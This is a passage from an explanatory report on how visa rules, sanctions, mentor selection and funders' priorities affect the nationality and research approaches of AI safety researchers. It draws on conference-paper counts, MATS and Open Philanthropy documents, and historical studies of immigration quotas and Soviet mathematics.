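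| Remote programmes | Pay and technology | People who cannot work unpaid, or who live where US companies do not offer their models | Mostly cost | An employer of record, or a teammate who runs the experiments |

The NeurIPS case does not fit the four questions. US sanctions can stop an American organisation from dealing with a researcher at all, and China can stop the researcher from leaving the country.

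People with experience can get past many of these obstacles. The H-1B lottery favours higher wages, the O-1 requires a strong record, and MATS reserves remote places for exceptional candidates. Newcomers who need a fellowship to build such a record have the fewest ways to get into one.

Having an organisation helps even more. A J-1 visa needs a designated sponsor, a grant from a donor-advised fund needs a charity to receive it, and a foreign salary often needs an employer of record. The main exception is someone who stays in their home country with a grant from a public charity and studies a model they can download. Marina could work that way in São Paulo, but she would have to find her own mentor.

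Nationality matters most for people whom several rules exclude at once. Marina can often get around a single rule by choosing another host, but an Iranian in Tehran with the same degree faces the US entry ban, sanctions and the AI companies' limits on where they offer their models.

Some organisations exclude more people than the law requires, as NeurIPS did before its correction and as Anthropic does by not arranging J-1 visas for its fellows. Such exclusions are the easiest to end because no law has to change.

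Nonprofits such as MATS give foreign fellows more help with visas than Anthropic does, so a richer host is not always an easier one for them. The June directive was an exception to most of these patterns, because it cut off senior staff as well as newcomers, and Americans as well as foreigners.

### Where safety researchers live and come from

Losing people could make the field less diverse in nationality, academic training (such as computer science or law) or research approach (such as interpretability or governance). These can vary separately. For example, a team from six countries may consist entirely of computer scientists working on interpretability.

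Nobody appears to have published a count of AI safety researchers by nationality. The closest figures show where authors work, so an Indian researcher at Berkeley counts towards the US share. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* gives each country's share of English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024. US organisations had at least one author on 21 percent of them, Chinese organisations on 12 percent, German organisations on 5 percent, and British and Indian organisations on 4 percent each. India's output grew almost sixteenfold over the period, while US output grew by 66 percent. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because some articles lack information about their authors' organisations.

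The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that authors at Chinese organisations tend to be less common in AI safety research than in AI research overall. The comparison covers only articles with English titles or abstracts, and it does not show whether the gap is due to law, funding or interest.

A smaller survey suggests that the field is based almost entirely in rich Western countries. Of the 93 AI safety and ethics researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), 47.3 percent were in North America and 44.1 percent in Europe. But the survey recruited mainly through one international conference, so it was likely to miss people who could not travel there.

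Among AI researchers in general, many have moved from one region to another. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed about 540 of them and found that 49.3 percent came from Asia, but only 18.1 percent lived there, while 45.2 percent lived in North America. Four respondents came from Africa, and one lived there.

The United States depends heavily on this migration. Just Security cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the country were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, a group that would include Americans with foreign degrees. Kraus reports that non-citizens earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields. If safety resembles the rest of AI, rules on foreigners affect most of the people a US safety group might hire. But the high share also shows that many foreigners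 get through, and it doesn't measure how many do not.

### What they work on

The clearest data on research approaches come from conference papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 2,182 were mainly about safety.

| Research approach | Papers | Share of safety papers |
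|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training models to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of how agents reason and choose) | 37 | 1.7% |
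| Governance, strategy and AI welfare | 28 | 1.3% |
| AI control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 1.3% |
| Other | 144 | 6.6% |

Three approaches account for 72 percent of the papers. The field as a whole is probably less lopsided, because the table includes only main conference papers. Theorists often publish on internet forums, governance researchers write reports, and the UK AI Security Institute and the AI companies release many of their tests for dangerous abilities themselves.

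The count also depends on how safety is defined. Silva used a narrow definition focused on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks. The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles over a similar period, more than 25 times Silva's count, although the Observatory also covered far more publications.

The range of disciplines looks narrow too. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. About 1 percent studied people, compared with about 10 percent of papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A psychologist studying how users respond to a manipulative chatbot would find few examples to follow in the safety papers.

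Silva argues that this narrowness affects whose suffering counts as a safety problem. None of the 2,182 abstracts named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that the method partly caused this result, because the instructions to the language models usually put social bias under ethics. A separate check avoided this problem by looking at the wording of all 254 papers focused on race. Only three described racial harm in terms of safety. But Silva did not record the authors' backgrounds, so the data cannot show whether a more diverse group of authors would have chosen different topics.

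### Whether excluding people changes the science

The best evidence that immigration rules can change a country's research comes from the 1920s, when US quotas sharply cut immigration from Eastern and Southern Europe. In *Immigration and Innovation*, Moser, Parsa and San (2025) traced the careers of 82,094 scientists in North America and estimated that by 1956 the United States had lost 1,164 scientists from those regions, or 38 a year.

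The quotas exempted students and professors, yet the estimated losses include 670 people who would have come as students and 122 who would have come as professors. Moser and colleagues suggest that declaring some nationalities unwanted deterred even people the law would have admitted. If today's entry bans and visa checks have a similar effect, counting refusals will miss much of the damage, because many people will never apply.

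Moser and colleagues measured the effect on research by dividing the physical sciences into 646 fields, including 332 in which scientists based in Eastern and Southern Europe had been active before the quotas. After 1924, US scientists' patents in those 332 fields fell by about 30 percent relative to the other fields. The relative fall was 51 percent in fields where those European scientists had outnumbered American ones. Canada had no such quotas, and its scientists showed no comparable decline, so a shortage of new ideas in the affected fields is an unlikely explanation.

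Most of the loss was indirect. Moser and colleagues estimate that the missing immigrants themselves would have produced only about 6 percent of the missing patents. The rest would have come from US-born scientists, fewer of whom worked in the affected fields after the quotas. Those who did also patented less, perhaps because they had lost potential collaborators. The case of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows how this could happen. The United States denied him a re-entry visa in 1954 and did not let him return until 1963. US scientists made up 60 percent of the new co-authors among his main collaborators before the refusal and 24 percent during his exclusion.

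The estimate of 1,164 missing scientists may be too high. It assumes that without the quotas, arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe would have kept pace with those from Northern and Western Europe, but refugees from Nazi Germany raised the latter in the 1930s. The comparison between fields does not depend on that number. A bigger problem with applying this history to AI safety is that excluded researchers can now write papers with American colleagues online, which was much harder in 1930. Exclusion may therefore harm safety research less than it harmed physics, except where the work requires access to a closed model or daily contact with a mentor.

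Evidence on other kinds of diversity also links who does research to what they produce. In *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science*, Hofstra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) examined about 1.2 million US doctoral theses. They measured novelty by counting pairs of concepts that no earlier thesis had linked, such as "HIV" and "monkeys". Women and non-white scholars introduced more new links than men and white scholars, but later researchers took up their links less often. Novel work also helped their careers less. As novelty rose well above the median, the gap between a discipline's majority and minority genders in the chance of a faculty career grew from 3.5 to 9.5 percent.

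If safety research works the same way, admitting more kinds of people will not be enough, because established researchers may still ignore their ideas. But Hofstra and colleagues studied gender and race, not nationality, and everyone in their data had earned a US doctorate. New links between concepts are also not necessarily good ones, and other researchers never took up about half of them. Part of the difference for women arose because they tended to connect more distant concepts, and such links may be harder for others to use.

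The collapse of the Soviet Union complicates the case for openness. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many to the United States. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that Americans working on the same topics as the émigrés became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper and more likely to move to a weaker institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost American ones, and there was no sign that total output grew much. Because jobs and journal space were limited, the immigrants partly displaced the Americans.

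A fellowship with a fixed number of places resembles that job market. If a visa refusal keeps someone out of MATS, a person on the waiting list can take the place, and the number of papers may hardly change. The loss would be larger if the excluded person would have founded an organisation or mentored others, because that would have created places for more people. Borjas and Doran cite a study by Fabian Waldinger, which found that doctoral students did worse after their leading supervisors left Germany in the Nazi era. A later study by Waldinger found no such loss among the colleagues who stayed behind.

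Soviet mathematics also shows that isolated researchers can develop different approaches. Americans published about three times as many papers as Soviet mathematicians overall, but in the late 1980s the Soviets published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, and only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. Some of these differences came from individuals, such as Andrey Kolmogorov, who built a school in Moscow around probability. Politics also contributed, since a statistician might have had to manipulate sensitive data.

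By the same logic, a safety group in Beijing cut off from Berkeley might develop methods that researchers in Berkeley would not have tried. But the Soviet Union paid its mathematicians and gave them students. A researcher in Lagos who cannot reach a fellowship may have neither a salary nor students, and is more likely to leave the field than to develop a new approach.

### Mentors, funders and selection

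Safety research might be narrow even with open borders, because the people who choose projects favour what they know. *MATS mentor selection* describes the MATS process for Winter 2024–25 as a "chain of trust". Advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and the mentors or fellows often choose the projects. An applicant whose idea interests no mentor has little chance of getting in to work on it, whatever their nationality.

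The supply of mentors limits the range of projects too. For Summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors at MATS, and 57 mentors supported 98 fellows. A suitable mentor can enable a fellow to pursue an unusual topic, but a visa does not help a fellow whose topic has no mentor.

In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support governance mentors. It later considered research diversity when choosing some of its mentors, and it now has separate tracks for theory, policy, security and biosecurity. It did this without any change in immigration law, which is good evidence that a programme can broaden its research by itself.

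One reader of the *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* objected in a comment that a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations and a fifth involved interpretability. The reader worried that MATS was choosing work with quick, visible results over more speculative ideas. The reply was that this mix was to be expected, because MATS was then mainly a programme for studying systems like today's. A single programme can reasonably specialise in this way, but if every programme made the same choice, none would train theorists.

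Fellows at Anthropic work on empirical questions that match the company's priorities. Its listed research areas include scalable oversight, AI control, interpretability, security and model welfare (whether models have interests that matter morally), but not agent foundations. Anthropic covers a wider range overall because it has separate posts for philosophers and fellowships in economics and policy. Still, an American theorist who can legally work may find no suitable project in the main fellowship.

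Funders' preferences could matter even more, because they affect many organisations at once. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical safety research in 21 areas. It favoured eight of them, including jailbreaks, AI control and experiments on whether models only pretend to share their developers' aims. It held proposals to a higher standard in three areas: conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, new ways to align superintelligence, and AI designs that are easier to understand. Open Philanthropy advised applicants considering several areas to avoid those three.

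Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew. The higher bar may still have been sensible, since a weak experiment can produce useful data while a weak theory may produce nothing. The list covered only one call for proposals, and Open Philanthropy ran another for governance. It did not publish its planned spending on each area with this call, so the list shows its preferences but not where the money went.

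Selection can greatly narrow the range of countries that receive funding, even without a nationality rule. The Alignment Project had applicants from 42 countries, but only eight of those countries received grants. Some narrowing was inevitable with so few grants, and countries with only one or two applicants would often have received nothing by chance. The grants did go to several disciplines, so the project was broader in discipline than in geography.

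Selection probably matters more than visas for the mix of approaches, as a rough calculation suggests. MATS made 126 offers for Summer 2026. Suppose 13 of those people could not enter the country and MATS replaced them from the waiting list. If one in five of the people excluded would have worked on theory, compared with one in ten of their replacements, the cohort would lose about one theorist. MATS could make up the difference by adding one theory mentor, since mentors averaged 1.7 fellows each in Summer 2025.

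This calculation leaves out people who never applied and foreign researchers who might have become mentors. It also leaves out legal rules that affect some research approaches more than others, such as export controls on weapons tests and model weights.

By contrast, the law has little direct effect on agent foundations research. A theorist doesn't need special access to models and can work from anywhere, so the small number of conference papers on the subject is more likely due to funding, mentorship and publishing habits than to export or visa rules.

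### The case for concentration

Some people would see little wrong with concentrating the field in a few cities and on a few problems. MATS strongly encourages fellows to attend in person so that they have daily contact with each other and with the wider safety community. Researchers in the same city can also find collaborators quickly and change jobs without moving. The studies of office workers and research teams in the discussion of remote programmes give this view some support, particularly for newcomers who need feedback.

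Silicon Valley, the obvious model for a research hub, became a leading centre of innovation with workers from many countries. According to Kraus, about 70 percent of its college-educated technology workers were born outside the United States, although this correlation does not prove that immigration caused its success. The example supports bringing researchers together, but it also suggests that a hub should be easy for foreigners to join. As a field comes to depend more on Berkeley, US visa rules increasingly affect who can take part in it.

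When researchers concentrate on a few approaches, those studying the same problem can share code, compare results and notice each other's mistakes. Mentors can also give newcomers projects that have a good chance of working within 12 weeks. In a small field with few experienced mentors, spreading people across 20 approaches could leave most of them with nobody to learn from.

The popular approaches might all fail. Open Philanthropy said there was an "important and salient possibility" that no current approach would be enough to align superintelligent systems. That is a strong reason to fund some unpopular work, even if most of it leads nowhere. It is a weaker reason to spread the field geographically, because Berkeley could host more theorists, and a remote programme could have members around the world all working on interpretability.

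### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would follow applicants through a programme's selection process. MATS applicants choose their preferred tracks, and MATS knows who receives an offer and presumably who then cannot come. If the share interested in theory fell sharply between application and offer, selection would be the cause. If it fell between offer and arrival, and most of those who did not come had visa problems, the cause would be the law. The test would miss people who never applied, and applicants' choices already depend on which tracks MATS offers. A short survey could reach some of the people who considered applying but did not.

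Funders could run a similar test in which immigration law matters much less. Open Philanthropy asked for a 300-word expression of interest before a full proposal, so it could compare the topics people suggested with those it funded. The UK AI Security Institute could do the same for the Alignment Project. If unusual approaches were common among serious applications but rare among grants, the funders' choices would be a more likely cause of that rarity than immigration law, though the funders would also need to compare the quality of the proposals.

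Another approach would be to test whether nationality predicts research approach. Someone could look up where each author of the safety papers that Silva classified did their undergraduate degree, as MacroPolo did for AI researchers in general. If authors from different countries work on similar topics once they reach the same university, visa rules keep people out of the field but exclude few distinct approaches. If their topics differ, the next step would be to check whether the differences last. Most of this information is public, but nobody appears to have combined it for safety research.

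Repeating the study of the 1920s quotas would be harder because safety research is a small field. A researcher could compare the approaches in which people from newly banned countries were active with other approaches, and use Canada as a check. But there were only 37 conference papers on agent foundations in six years, so even a large fall in that number might be impossible to distinguish from chance.

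The alumni data in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* cannot answer the question because they leave out everyone whom a visa officer or mentor turned away. MATS could begin to answer it by publishing, for each track, how many foreigners and Americans applied, received an offer and arrived, and how many of those who had an offer but did not arrive had visa problems. It would need to combine several cohorts to protect privacy, since a count of one theorist from a small country would identify that person.
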